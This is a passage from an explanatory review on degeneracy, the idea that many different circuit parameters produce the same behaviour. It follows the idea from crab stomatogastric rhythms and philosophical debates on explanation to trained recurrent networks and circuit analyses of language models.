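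Fyon, Franci and colleagues (2026), in *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators*, used the controller to switch a whole network between rhythms without changing its connections. The network is designed for a four-legged robot and uses model STG neurons. Four motor neurons drive the legs, and two half-centres inhibit them, one in the pattern of a gallop and the other in the pattern of a trot. The half-centre whose cells burst imposes its pattern, while the cells of the other fire steadily. To switch from gallop to trot, the controller makes the gallop cells fire steadily and the trot cells burst.

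The group built 200 versions of the network, with channel conductances that varied up to fivefold, and all 200 switched from gallop to trot. A simpler design, with one controlling neuron for each gait instead of a half-centre, did not produce a stable gait in any of 20 simulations. Fyon and colleagues had predicted this from the symmetry of the connections. In a gallop the front and hind legs move half a cycle apart, so the controlling cells also need to alternate, and a single neuron has no partner to alternate with.

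These results show that such a controller can work, but not that crabs have one. All 200 networks had the same connections and synaptic strengths, while synapses vary considerably between crabs. The gait simulations also had no fixed modulator for comparison, so the evidence that feedback is necessary comes from the single-neuron study.

The controller also requires the values of all the cell's other conductances, which no known mechanism lets a neuron measure directly. A living neuron would have to rely on indirect signals such as calcium. The nearest known example is the lobster's LP neuron, in which dopamine makes the H current adjust to the cell's activity, which restores the phase at which LP fires. That adjustment depends on a single current and takes up to an hour, much longer than most of the changes that neuromodulators produce in the STG.

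## What becomes of the single circuit explanation

The conductances of a pyloric circuit determine its rhythm, but many different sets of conductances can produce the same rhythm. Physiologists usually explain a rhythm by describing the circuit that produces it, so it is unclear which circuit they should describe.

### Three kinds of uniqueness

Neuroscientists often treat their measurements as if they followed a single function, y = f(x), in which the same input x always gives the same output y. In *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, Paclet and Duprat (2026) borrow an alternative from the neuroscientist Christophe Bernard, y = fᵢ(x), where i is an individual animal with its own parameters. In the STG the function also depends on which modulators are present, so it needs a second label, s, for the animal's state. The claim that a circuit has one explanation can then mean three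 different things.

| Question | In symbols | Evidence from the STG |
|---|---|---|
| Do all individuals have the same mechanism? | Does f change with i? | The core wiring is the same, but several conductances vary severalfold |
| Does one individual use the same mechanism in every state? | Does f change with s? | The chewing rhythm depends on different currents under MCN1 and CabPK |
| Do the data single out one mechanism? | Do the data fix f? | A recording of the rhythm does not, though further tests narrow the choice |

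The last question is whether the circuit is identifiable, meaning that the available evidence singles out one explanation or one set of parameters. Identifiability depends on the evidence as well as on the animals. Even if every crab had identical conductances, a recording of the pyloric rhythm would not reveal them. An experimenter who could measure every channel and synapse could identify each crab's parameters even if the crabs differed widely.

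A model lacks structural identifiability when more data of the same kind would not help determine its parameters. For example, a resting voltage of −50 mV in the toy cell is compatible with a whole plane of conductances, however precisely the voltage is measured. In other cases, the data are too noisy to determine the parameters, which is a lack of practical identifiability. The 2009 estimates of AB's and PD's separate inputs to LP have this problem, and more accurate voltage measurements would distinguish the two inputs better.

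### The case against a single explanation

A mechanistic explanation describes a system's parts, their activities and their organization. In *How to Explain Degenerate Mechanisms*, the philosopher Fan argues that degeneracy makes such explanations hard to generalize. One crab's rhythm depends on different conductances from another's, so a list of the first crab's values does not explain the second crab's rhythm.

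Researchers usually get around this by building one model from mean values and treating it as typical. Fan points out that this method fails when averaging hides correlations among the parameters, as it did for the one-spike bursters that Golowasch and colleagues simulated.

According to *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, some of the connectivity diagrams from 60 or 70 years ago may have rested on one or two observations. Such small samples probably did less harm for wiring than they would have for conductances, since the core pyloric connections are the same in lobsters and crabs.

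The argument assumes that an explanation has to list conductances. The usual reply is that an explanation can instead describe what all the solutions share. The toy cells at (3, 1, 1), (6, 2, 2) and (3, 6, 0) have different conductances, but all satisfy g₁ = 0.5g₂ + 2.5g₃, which explains why each rests at −50 mV. The equation also predicts that, with g₃ fixed, if g₂ rises by 2, g₁ has to rise by 1 to keep the voltage the same, whatever the starting cell.

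### Two shared constraints in the pyloric circuit

The 2004 search gives two candidates for this kind of explanation in the pyloric circuit. One is that the pacemaker kernel largely sets the period, and the other is that the synapse from LP to PY has to be weak.

The claim about the pacemaker helps experimenters choose which cells to change to speed up or slow down the rhythm. But the modellers partly built the claim into their search. They accepted only kernels that burst on their own every 1 to 2 seconds, so the search could not have found a pyloric rhythm that works without a pacemaker. The many-to-one problem also remains within the pacemaker kernel, because kernels with different channels can have nearly the same period.

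The claim also does not hold equally well in every state. When the peptide Gly¹-SIFamide makes the LPG neurons produce slow bursts, the kernel still generates the pyloric rhythm, but the rhythm's period then depends on cells outside the kernel.

The constraint on the LP-to-PY synapse is firmer, because the modellers did not build it into the search, but it explains little by itself. Half of the 20,250,000 circuits had a conductance of 3 nS or less at this synapse. About 452,000 of these were pyloric, or 4.5 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent of all circuits. A weak synapse is therefore nearly necessary for the rhythm but far from sufficient.

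The explanation also depends on what counts as the right output. A circuit with a strong synapse can produce bursts in the correct order, but not with the timing seen in real lobsters.

Working circuits can share a feature that doesn't explain why they work. Every working circuit in the search has the same LP sodium conductance, but only because the modellers picked five LP models that all had it. A shared feature is evidence about the mechanism only if the search varied it and the circuits failed when it changed. Even then, such constraints explain only why a circuit works at all. Explaining why one crab's rhythm crashes at a lower temperature than another's still requires the actual conductances.

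### Reporting a population of models

In *Multiple models to capture the variability in biological neurons and networks*, Marder and Taylor (2011) recommend building a population of models that captures the behaviour of the animals that supplied the data, instead of a single model of a generic neuron or circuit. Comparing models that behave alike but differ internally can then reveal unsuspected compensation. Lamb and Calabrese (2012) make the same recommendation because several kinds of network tolerate 2- to 5-fold variation in their parameters.

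*A population of in silico models*, a study of human sensory neurons, describes the usual procedure:

1. Build a baseline model of the Hodgkin–Huxley type.
2. Choose which parameters to vary, usually the maximal conductances.
3. Simulate many combinations of values.
4. Keep the models whose voltage traces have features within the range recorded from real cells.

A researcher can then check a claim about the mechanism in every model that passes. Fournier and colleagues did this and found that all 100 of their pyloric circuits tolerated changes in synapses better than changes in channels. *Variability in cardiac electrophysiology*, a review from a field that has adopted the method for heart cells, describes a population of model neurons in which more sodium conductance made the neurons fire faster when the input was weak and slower when it was strong. The added conductance had this effect because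 it changed how much potassium current was available.

A constraint found in a population of models can also depend on the kind of model. Hudson and Prinz found that the A and H currents were correlated in their database of single-point neurons. *Using Multi-Compartment Ensemble Modeling As an Investigative Tool* reports the same relationship in models of an inhibitory neuron in the hippocampus, but only when the H channels were in the dendrites as well as the cell body. Single-point models cannot represent where channels are located, so a rule that appears general in them may hold for only some of the more detailed models.

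As in the 2004 search, the number of models that pass depends on which values the modeller sampled, so it does not measure how common each solution is in animals.

Fan defends the method as "population-based mechanistic explanation". This fits how many physiologists now work, but it changes what they are explaining. They can use a population to explain why crabs with normal rhythms respond differently to heat, but to explain one crab's response they still need that crab's parameters.

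### A measure of degeneracy

Populations of models show how different the solutions are but do not give degeneracy a number. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman (1999), in *Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks*, proposed one based on mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a set of elements A and an output O it is

MI(A; O) = H(A) + H(O) − H(A, O)

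where H is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable. Mutual information is symmetric, so it does not show whether A drives O or O drives A. Tononi and colleagues therefore inject random noise into A and measure the information between A and the output, written MIᴾ. If X is the whole system of n elements, the redundancy R and degeneracy D are

R = Σᵢ MIᴾ(Xᵢ; O) − MIᴾ(X; O)

D = Σₖ [ ⟨MIᴾ(Xᵏ; O)⟩ − (k/n) MIᴾ(X; O) ]

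Here Xᵢ is a single element, Xᵏ is a subset of k elements, the angle brackets denote an average over all subsets of that size, and k runs from 1 to n. If each element contributed independently, a subset of k elements would on average carry a fraction k/n of the total information, and D would be zero. D is large when small subsets carry much more than this fraction.

With two elements, A and B, the term for k = 2 vanishes, which leaves

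D = ½ [MIᴾ(A; O) + MIᴾ(B; O) − MIᴾ(A and B; O)] = R/2

The table applies this to three pairs, with information in bits.

| Pair | A alone | B alone | Both | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each controls a different output bit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact copies, both controlling the same bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both control one shared bit, and each controls one of its own | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |

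The last pair is degenerate in the ordinary sense, because its elements overlap but still do different things. It scores the same as the exact copies, so the measure cannot separate degeneracy from redundancy when there are only two elements. With three elements, it can separate them a little. Three copies that control the same two bits have R = 4 and D = 2, whereas three elements in which each pair shares a different bit have R = 3 and D = 2.

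A system of n copies of a one-bit element has D = (n − 1)/2, which is not low. This conflicts with Paclet and Duprat, who use the same formula and argue that overlap between exact copies cancels out, leaving a fully redundant system with almost no degeneracy. The simulations of Tononi and colleagues did find low degeneracy in redundant networks and in networks of independent elements, and high degeneracy when elements had both similar and independent effects. But the low scores in the simulations probably depend on how injected noise spreads through a connected network, which simple bit-counting ignores.

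The measure has other problems. In *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks*, Kocaoglu and Alexander (2022) applied it to networks of ten on-off elements and found that cutting connections raised the score. They suspected that elements stuck in one state were inflating it. When they made each element occasionally flip at random, cutting connections lowered the score, as they had expected. The number of subsets to perturb also doubles with each added element. In *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011) note that a network of 100 nodes has more than 10³⁰ subsets. The 26 neurons of a crab's STG have about 67 million, far too many to test in a living ganglion.

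More importantly, D describes the overlap between parts of one system. In a model of one crab's circuit, it could measure the overlap between AB and PD, which both inhibit LP. The 452,516 pyloric circuits are alternatives, not parts acting together on one output, so D does not directly apply to them.

### Whether the pyloric search found degeneracy

Paclet and Duprat argue that to show degeneracy, researchers must identify several solutions that produce the same behaviour, characterize how each works, and test them in contexts they were not selected for. Interchangeable solutions would succeed or fail together in a new context, whereas degenerate ones would sometimes diverge. Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated each circuit under only one condition, so on this view their search showed that many solutions exist but not that they are degenerate.

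A 2021 study by Daniel Powell, Marder and Michael Nusbaum, separate from Powell's work on temperature, did test two solutions in new contexts. It compared the chewing rhythms that MCN1 and CabPK produce. The rhythms respond differently to the hormone CCAP but alike to the sensory neuron GPR. CCAP acted on the same current in the same neuron in both rhythms, so the different responses had to come from the mechanisms that generate the rhythms. Paclet and Duprat say that this fully meets the conditions for degeneracy, but also that it meets only two of their three general conditions, partly because the isolated ganglion had no body or sensory feedback. This is hard to follow, since their list of conditions does not mention a body.

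The requirement for a new context is reasonable, but Vargas and Prinz had already met part of it in 2007. Only some of the 2004 circuits passed their simulated tests, so the solutions do diverge, at least in the model. The disagreement is also partly about definitions, since the 2004 circuits meet Edelman and Gally's definition without any further test.

The two cases also concern different kinds of degeneracy. The pyloric search compares circuits that might belong to different animals, while the gastric mill experiments compare two states that one ganglion can enter, so the degeneracy found in those experiments is not evidence that crabs differ from one another.

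Paclet and Duprat argue that degeneracy is a relation between a system, an output and a perturbation. They compare it to solubility, which a substance has only with respect to a solvent. On their account, the two chewing rhythms are degenerate under CCAP and redundant under GPR. Calling them redundant under GPR seems too strong, because GPR probably produces its similar effects through different synapses in the two rhythms. A matching response to one perturbation is only weak evidence that two mechanisms are interchangeable.

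Their point about the output is more persuasive. In a model of a spinal circuit that moves an elbow with two muscles, removing feedback from the tendons still allowed smooth movements but abolished the three-burst muscle pattern typical of fast movements. The smallest circuit that produces the movement therefore depends on whether that pattern counts as part of the movement. Similarly, the LP-to-PY synapse must be weak only if realistic timing counts as part of the output.

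### Multiple realization

Philosophers have long debated whether one function can have several physical bases, an idea called multiple realization. Hilary Putnam argued in the 1960s that creatures with very different nervous systems, such as humans and octopuses, could all feel pain, so pain cannot be identical to one kind of brain state. Whether the STG is an example of multiple realization depends on how different two mechanisms must be to count as different kinds.

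In *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016), Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro require realizers to differ in ways that matter to how they perform the function, and by more than individuals ordinarily vary. Two crabs with different amounts of the same channels would probably fail this test, because their circuits work in the same way. The MCN1 and CabPK rhythms are a stronger candidate for multiple realization, since different currents trigger the LG burst and the AB neuron is necessary for only one of them.

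Kenneth Aizawa's standard is easier to meet. In *Multiple Realization by Compensatory Differences* (2013), he argues that a property is multiply realized when a change in one underlying factor offsets a change in another. The toy cells count by this standard, because a larger g₂ makes up for a smaller g₃ at the same resting voltage. Two crabs whose channels compensate for one another would also count. The cell at (3, 6, 0) is a harder case for Polger and Shapiro, because it lacks one type of channel altogether.

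William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale raised a different objection in 1999, arguing that multiple realization can seem common because researchers describe functions coarsely and brains finely. If physiologists describe the two chewing rhythms only by period and burst timing, one function has two mechanisms, but if they include the response to CCAP, the functions differ too. Physiologists have good reason to use the coarser description when they study how a crab chews at a given moment, but it is not enough to predict how the rhythm changes after a hormone arrives.

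The philosophers could all accept the same measurements and still disagree about the label, so the experiments depend little on which of them is right. Fan's worry about generalization is more practical because it concerns whether a result from one crab can predict what another crab will do.

### Drift and selection

Natural selection acts on how well an animal chews and filters its food, and only indirectly on a particular conductance. Prinz and colleagues argued in 2004 that a network's output might be more tightly regulated than many of the properties that produce it. If so, conductances could drift over evolution as long as the rhythm stays the same.

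In *Evolution as Explanation*, Kim (2022) explains when drift, the random change in gene frequencies from one generation to the next, matters. The strength of drift is roughly 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the effective size of the breeding population. The strength of selection is s, the fraction by which a variant's fitness falls short of the best one's. The ratio of selection to drift is therefore Nₑs. In a population with Nₑ = 10,000, selection dominates for a variant that lowers fitness by 1 per cent (Nₑs = 100), while the fate of one that lowers it by one part in a million is mostly chance (Nₑs = 0.01). Kim proposes that the balance between selection and drift differs from one level of biology to another, so an efficient neural code could coexist with inefficient features at the level of genes.

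This can be combined with the stiff and soft combinations of parameters. Suppose that moving a distance x along one combination lowers fitness by s = ½λx². Drift dominates until Nₑs is about 1, which happens at

x ≈ √(2 / (Nₑλ))

A combination with a λ one hundred times smaller can therefore drift ten times as far. On this reading, the variation itself need not be beneficial, whereas Edelman and Gally call degeneracy both necessary for natural selection and an inevitable result of it. Drift would explain why selection inevitably produces degeneracy. Whether selection requires degeneracy is harder to test in crabs, although hidden differences would give selection something to act on if, for example, the sea became warm enough to expose them.

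The weak point in applying this to the STG is that genes do not directly encode a neuron's final conductances. If a calcium rule sets them, drift would act on the genes behind that rule, and two crabs with the same genes could still end up with different conductances. Selection also acts across the temperatures and modulators that a crab encounters, so fewer changes are neutral than one would infer from a single recording. Bauer and colleagues also argued that wide variation is compatible with strong selection. Raising the offspring of known parents in identical tanks and comparing their conductances would help to show how much of the variation is inherited.

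## Trained networks with several circuits for one behaviour

Breeding crabs to find out why their conductances differ would take years, but a related question is much quicker to study in artificial neural networks, because a researcher can train hundreds of them on one task and read every parameter. A unit in such a network multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple function. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error. To explain a behaviour, researchers look for its circuit, the subset of units and connections that carries it out.

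Different structures can produce the same behaviour for three reasons. Some changes to the weights cancel exactly, so every output stays the same. Separate training runs can end in different solutions, much as individual crabs do. Within a single trained network, several subsets of the connections can each reproduce the behaviour.

### Changes that cancel exactly

Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on a positive total unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A unit with input weight w, bias b and output weight v adds v · max(0, wx + b) to the next layer. For any positive number a,

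(v/a) · max(0, awx + ab) = v · max(0, wx + b)

so multiplying the input weight and bias by a and dividing the output weight by a changes nothing. With no bias, a unit with weights (2, 3) passes on 6x for every positive x, and so does a unit with weights (20, 0.3).

The conductances of the toy STG cell can be scaled in a similar way. The cell rests at −50 mV with conductances of (3, 1, 1) or (6, 2, 2), but an injected current moves its voltage twice as far with the first set as with the second. The two ReLU units respond identically to every input, so only a change to their weights can distinguish them. Adding 0.1 to the output weight adds 0.2x to the output of the first unit and 2x to that of the second.

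The order of the units is also arbitrary. Two units in a layer can swap places, along with all their connections, without affecting the output. A layer of 128 units has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ possible orders, so unit 17 in one network has no particular counterpart in another. STG physiologists don't have this problem because the same identified neurons recur in every crab.

Arbitrary order can make the average of two networks useless. Take two units with output weights of 1 and no bias. With input weights of 1 and −1, the network computes

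max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|

A second network with input weights of −1 and 1 computes the same function. The average of the two networks has input weights of 0 and 0, so its output is always zero. Swapping the units of one network before averaging solves the problem. Relabelling would not have fixed the average of the one-spike bursters that Golowasch and colleagues simulated, because that average fell in a gap between two groups of cells that really differed.

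### Another meaning of "degeneracy"

Researchers who study the mathematics of training call a network degenerate when many choices of parameters give the same function or the same loss. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) treat this as an obstacle in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, because parameters that do not affect the computation hide the ones that do. In a language model's attention heads, for example, only the product of two weight matrices affects the output, so the entries of either matrix mean little by themselves.

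Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this freedom by the volume of parameter space in which the loss is less than ε above its minimum. Close to the minimum, the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, and λ is called the learning coefficient. If N_free of the N parameters have no effect on the loss and each of the others adds a quadratic term, then

λ = (N − N_free)/2

The effective number of parameters is therefore 2λ. If the toy cell's loss is the squared difference between its resting voltage and −50 mV, its three conductances can vary in two independent directions within the plane of solutions, so λ is ½ and the cell has one effective parameter.

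The effective parameter count depends on how much error one tolerates. Bushnaq and colleagues consider a single weight w with loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is small. If c = 0.1, the two terms are equal at w = 0.1. Further out, the quartic term dominates and the effective count is about ½, while very close to the minimum it is 1. The same applies to Bauer and colleagues' soft combinations of channels, because a combination with a tiny effect on the rhythm counts as free only if the animal can tolerate that effect. How to choose the tolerance for networks is still an open problem.

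Equal loss also doesn't guarantee equal behaviour, because two networks can make the same average error by failing on different inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore replace the training loss with the average squared difference between a network's outputs and the original network's, which is zero only when the two networks agree on every training example.

Degeneracy in Edelman and Gally's sense requires structurally different elements. The ReLU units with weights (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) are degenerate in the loss-landscape sense, but they compute the same function in the same way. Conversely, two networks could solve a task by different mechanisms even if neither had any free parameters. Researchers studying training runs mostly use the word in the biologists' sense.

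### Comparing thousands of training runs

Neuroscientists often train recurrent networks, whose units feed back onto one another, and then analyse one of them as a model of a brain circuit. This assumes that another training run would produce much the same network. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that networks trained on the same task fell into a handful of types. Some of the differences appeared only when the researchers tested the networks on conditions outside their training, just as heat reveals differences between crabs.

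*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes networks trained to switch between rhythms, the training task closest to the STG's own work. Different runs produced different internal structures with the same relationship between input and output, which the researchers compare to the degeneracy of biological circuits. Some features recurred across runs. In most runs, for example, the units that generated the slow theta rhythm remained relatively independent of the rest. The researchers recommend repeating the training to distinguish such features from those that arise by chance in a single run.

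Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks to find out what makes solutions vary. They used four tasks: remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, tracking a position from speed and direction, and producing a sine wave of a requested frequency. They chose the sine wave as an analogue of central pattern generators. In each condition, they trained 50 networks until all had reached a similar low loss, and then compared them in three ways:

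- **Activity.** For each network, they fitted a linear rule that predicts the next state from recent ones, then measured how far the rules of two networks differed after the best rotation.
- **Weights.** They measured the distance between two networks' recurrent weights after reordering the units to match as well as possible.
- **Behaviour.** They doubled the length of the trial, or of the delay in the pulse task, and measured how much the error varied between networks.

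| Change | Activity | Weights | Error on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | further apart | more alike |
| More reshaping of internal activity in training | more alike | further apart | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | closer | more alike |
| Penalty that favours sparse or low-rank weights | more alike | closer | more alike |

When the researchers made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay, or asking for the size of a difference as well as its sign, the activity of different networks became more alike. This fits the argument that each condition a crab's circuit must meet rules out some solutions.

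The results for the weights are harder to interpret. Networks trained on harder tasks moved further from their starting weights, and the distance between two sets of weights grows with the size of the weights, even if their patterns are no more different. The distance measure also accounts for reordered units but not for reversed signs. These networks use the function tanh, for which tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so reversing the sign of a unit's input weights, bias and output weights doesn't change the network's output. Two equivalent networks could therefore appear far apart.

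The normalization may partly explain the effect of network size on the weights. A network of n units has n² recurrent weights. If matched weights typically differ by δ, the distance is √(n²δ²) = nδ. Huang and colleagues describe dividing this distance by the number of weights, which gives δ/n. Going from 64 to 256 units would therefore cut the value to a quarter even if matched weights still differed by δ. The results for activity do not have this problem.

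The behavioural measure compares only the sizes of errors, so it can rate networks that fail in different ways as similar. Training that changed networks' internal activity more made that activity more similar across networks, but it also made the sizes of their errors on longer trials vary more, possibly because the networks had overfitted the training trials. Networks with similar activity on a familiar task may therefore behave differently on a new one.

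In a plain-language summary of the work, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks, penalties or harder tasks for finding a shared mechanism, and smaller networks or training that changes internal activity less for modelling differences between individuals. The second recommendation resembles Marder and Taylor's advice to build populations of models. The first needs some care, because training settings that make networks agree do not necessarily lead them to the solution an animal uses.

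### When every run finds the same solution

In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained networks to keep a running total of whichever of two noisy signals a cue selected. They used ten random starts at each of four scales of initial weights. All forty networks found the same kind of solution, though this does not show that it is the only one. Each network had a line of near-resting states for each cue, and the position along the line stored the total.

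They then trained a new network on the same task with an added penalty:

total loss = task loss + λ × similarity

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the similarity is how well a linear formula can predict the first network's activity from the new network's. If the penalty had instead measured how well the first network's activity predicts the new network's, a new network could have kept the old solution and lowered its penalty by adding a lot of irrelevant activity.

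The penalized networks solved the task with oscillating activity instead of storing the total on a line of resting states. On a memory task with three on-off channels, they also stored memories without the stable resting states that standard networks use. Some of these alternative solutions performed better than the standard one under difficult conditions outside the training range.

Huang and colleagues measured how far apart networks were, and networks with the same line of resting states can still differ in detail, so the variety they found need not conflict with this result. Qian and Pehlevan also found that standard networks clustered by the scale of their initial weights, but these clusters were much closer to one another than to the alternatives. Huang and colleagues did not test whether their networks fell into qualitatively different types, and list this as future work.

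Training therefore reaches only some of the working solutions, much as O'Leary's calcium rule reached a particular subset of the conductances that made a neuron burst. *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) shows why with a simple task, in which a linear network receives a brief pulse and must output the pulse's size after a delay τ. Training from small initial weights favours solutions with small weights, in which a single pattern of activity persists through the delay.

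Persistent activity is costly if a circuit has to pay for it. Suppose the stored pattern fades at rate a. It has to start at e^(aτ) times its final size, and its total squared activity is

∫₀^∞ (e^(aτ) e^(−at))² dt = e^(2aτ)/(2a)

The smallest possible value, at a = 1/(2τ), is eτ, or about 2.7τ. A chain of N units that passes the signal along and amplifies it just before the output can reduce this value to about πτ/N, or 0.03τ for 100 units. But the chain needs large weights, and Qian and Pehlevan found that networks with very low activity were the most sensitive to noise.

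A brain that has to keep its activity low might therefore use a solution that ordinary training rarely finds. In earlier work that Qian and Pehlevan cite, a large population of trained networks covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with recordings from animals. Repeating the training shows which solutions the procedure tends to produce, but it can miss others that would work.

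### Every explanation of a small network

Even a single network with known weights can have many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit and run each one with the rest of the network removed.

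One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. When each unit was read as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, there were on average 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. For example, a unit that sums the two inputs has an activity of 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible inputs. It is an OR gate if activity above 0.5 counts as "on", and an AND gate if the threshold is 1.5.

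Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", among other ways. The researchers tested two of the 56 formulas they had listed, searching for groups of units that matched each formula's intermediate steps. Units counted as a match only if changing them affected the output in the same way as changing the corresponding step in the formula. Both formulas had perfect matches, 159 in total.

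| Hidden units per layer | Median readings of circuits | Median matches to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

No network had exactly one circuit with one interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match to an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

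The number of circuits overstates the number of mechanisms, because a working circuit usually still works after a connection that does nothing is added. Six such connections, each present or absent, turn one circuit into 2⁶ = 64. These extra connections do not explain how two different formulas can both match the network perfectly. The researchers also left the denser circuits out of their larger survey, so those counts are too low in that respect.

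Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps to control it. Or they could set stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out. Choosing the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

### Different circuits in a language model

Listing every circuit is impossible in a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Its layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Automated methods start from the whole network and delete the connections that affect the output least. The remaining connections are the circuit.

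Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026) applied one such method to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each model saw a sequence of five words followed by a sixth, and later saw the first five again and had to supply the sixth. The group drew four sets of words from different frequency ranges, from rare to common, and added a fifth, mixed set. Three repetitions for each model and word set produced 75 circuits.

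Circuits for rare and common words differed, but so did repeated extractions for words of the same frequency. In the largest model, two extractions from the same frequency range shared 38.5 per cent of all the connections found in either, and two from different ranges shared 36.6 per cent. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were also larger than those for common words.

To test whether these differences mattered, the group started with the connections common to all five sets of words and added those found for only one set. The added connections helped with the other sets 81 to 97 per cent as much as with their own. In every model but the smallest, the connections that appeared in most sets recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activity between rare-word and common-word inputs also indicated that the model represents both in the same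 way.

To check that its method could detect a real difference, the group trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In the six networks where separate ablations had confirmed that the rules relied on different components, the method found different circuits with different functions. The test on the Pythia models could still have missed advantages smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points, or differences in individual features within a component.

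Bayat Makou and colleagues compare these interchangeable circuits to biological degeneracy. The circuits probably don't meet Paclet and Duprat's standard for degeneracy, which requires solutions to diverge in some new context, because they mostly transferred. They are also overlapping samples of a single network in which all the connections work at once, whereas two crabs have separate circuits. A closer parallel would be several physiologists each listing a different subset of one crab's connections as enough to produce the rhythm.

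The result also depends on how researchers test a circuit. Some keep every outgoing connection from its components, including those the method did not select. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this inflated a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

### Components or neurons

The choice of parts also affects whether a circuit looks unique. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, first from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, then from individual neurons within the MLP blocks. They tested whether the same parts recurred across examples of a task, and whether ablating a task's own circuit did more damage than ablating another task's.

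| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's common circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Damage from ablating a task's own circuit | about the same as from another task's | much greater than from another task's |

The large parts recur because nearly every task uses them. In the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, this is almost guaranteed. A circuit in this study consisted of the top 10 per cent of components, or about 23 of this model's 234, and in the Gemma models more than 93 per cent of these were MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, so such a circuit has to contain most of them, whatever the task.

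A second extraction method found a largely different circuit for the same task. Its overlap with the first method's circuit was only 0.23 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. With heads and blocks as the parts, the choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

STG physiologists can use identified neurons as natural parts of a circuit, but they still have to choose a level of description. The MCN1 and CabPK chewing rhythms, for example, involve largely the same neurons but differ in their currents.

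### Sets of neurons and ways to remove them

Yavuz (2026, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*) selected 12 neurons at a time and tested all 4,096 subsets. In one experiment, three language models answered two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate step is Simba and the answer is Scar. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activity from a question about the main character alone into the two-step questions, and most answers changed to the intermediate one. Copying the activity of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

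Often only a few of the 12 neurons were necessary, between one and eight depending on the question and model. Two sets with no neurons in common could each change the answer for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. This was much more common when the model only slightly preferred the correct answer (13 of 15 questions) than when it strongly preferred it (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data.

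Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the score of the correct answer, relative to the alternative, by 1 point. If the correct answer leads by 1.5 points, any two neurons can change the model's answer, so the 12 can be divided into six separate pairs that can each do so. If it leads by 6.5 points, seven neurons are needed, and any two sets of seven share at least two neurons. The neurons work the same way in both cases, so the existence of separate sets partly reflects how close the model was to changing its answer.

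Different ways of removing neurons can also lead to opposite conclusions. In the other experiment, a model chose between two possible capitals of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the correct answer by 27 per cent, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the activity of these 12 neurons with their activity on other questions had almost no effect either. Their activity barely changed from question to question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 around a typical size of 2.53. Setting them to zero removed a constant signal that the model needed, and Yavuz found no evidence that this signal carried information about the particular country.

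Similarly, during the CabPK rhythm in the STG, I_MI supplies the LG neuron with a steady inward current. Cancelling this current stops the rhythm, even though the current does not time the bursts, so an ablation can show that a part is necessary without showing what it contributes.

The three studies of language models each compared ways of removing parts:

| Study and question | Set to zero | Set to the average | Replaced from another input |
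|---|---|---|---|
| Yavuz: do the 12 neurons affect the choice of capital? | yes, by 27% | almost no effect | almost no effect |
| Bayat Makou and colleagues: do connections found for one word frequency help it most? | no clear advantage | no significant advantage | small but significant advantage |
| Li and Subramani: are circuits of heads and blocks specific to a task? | no | no | not the main test |

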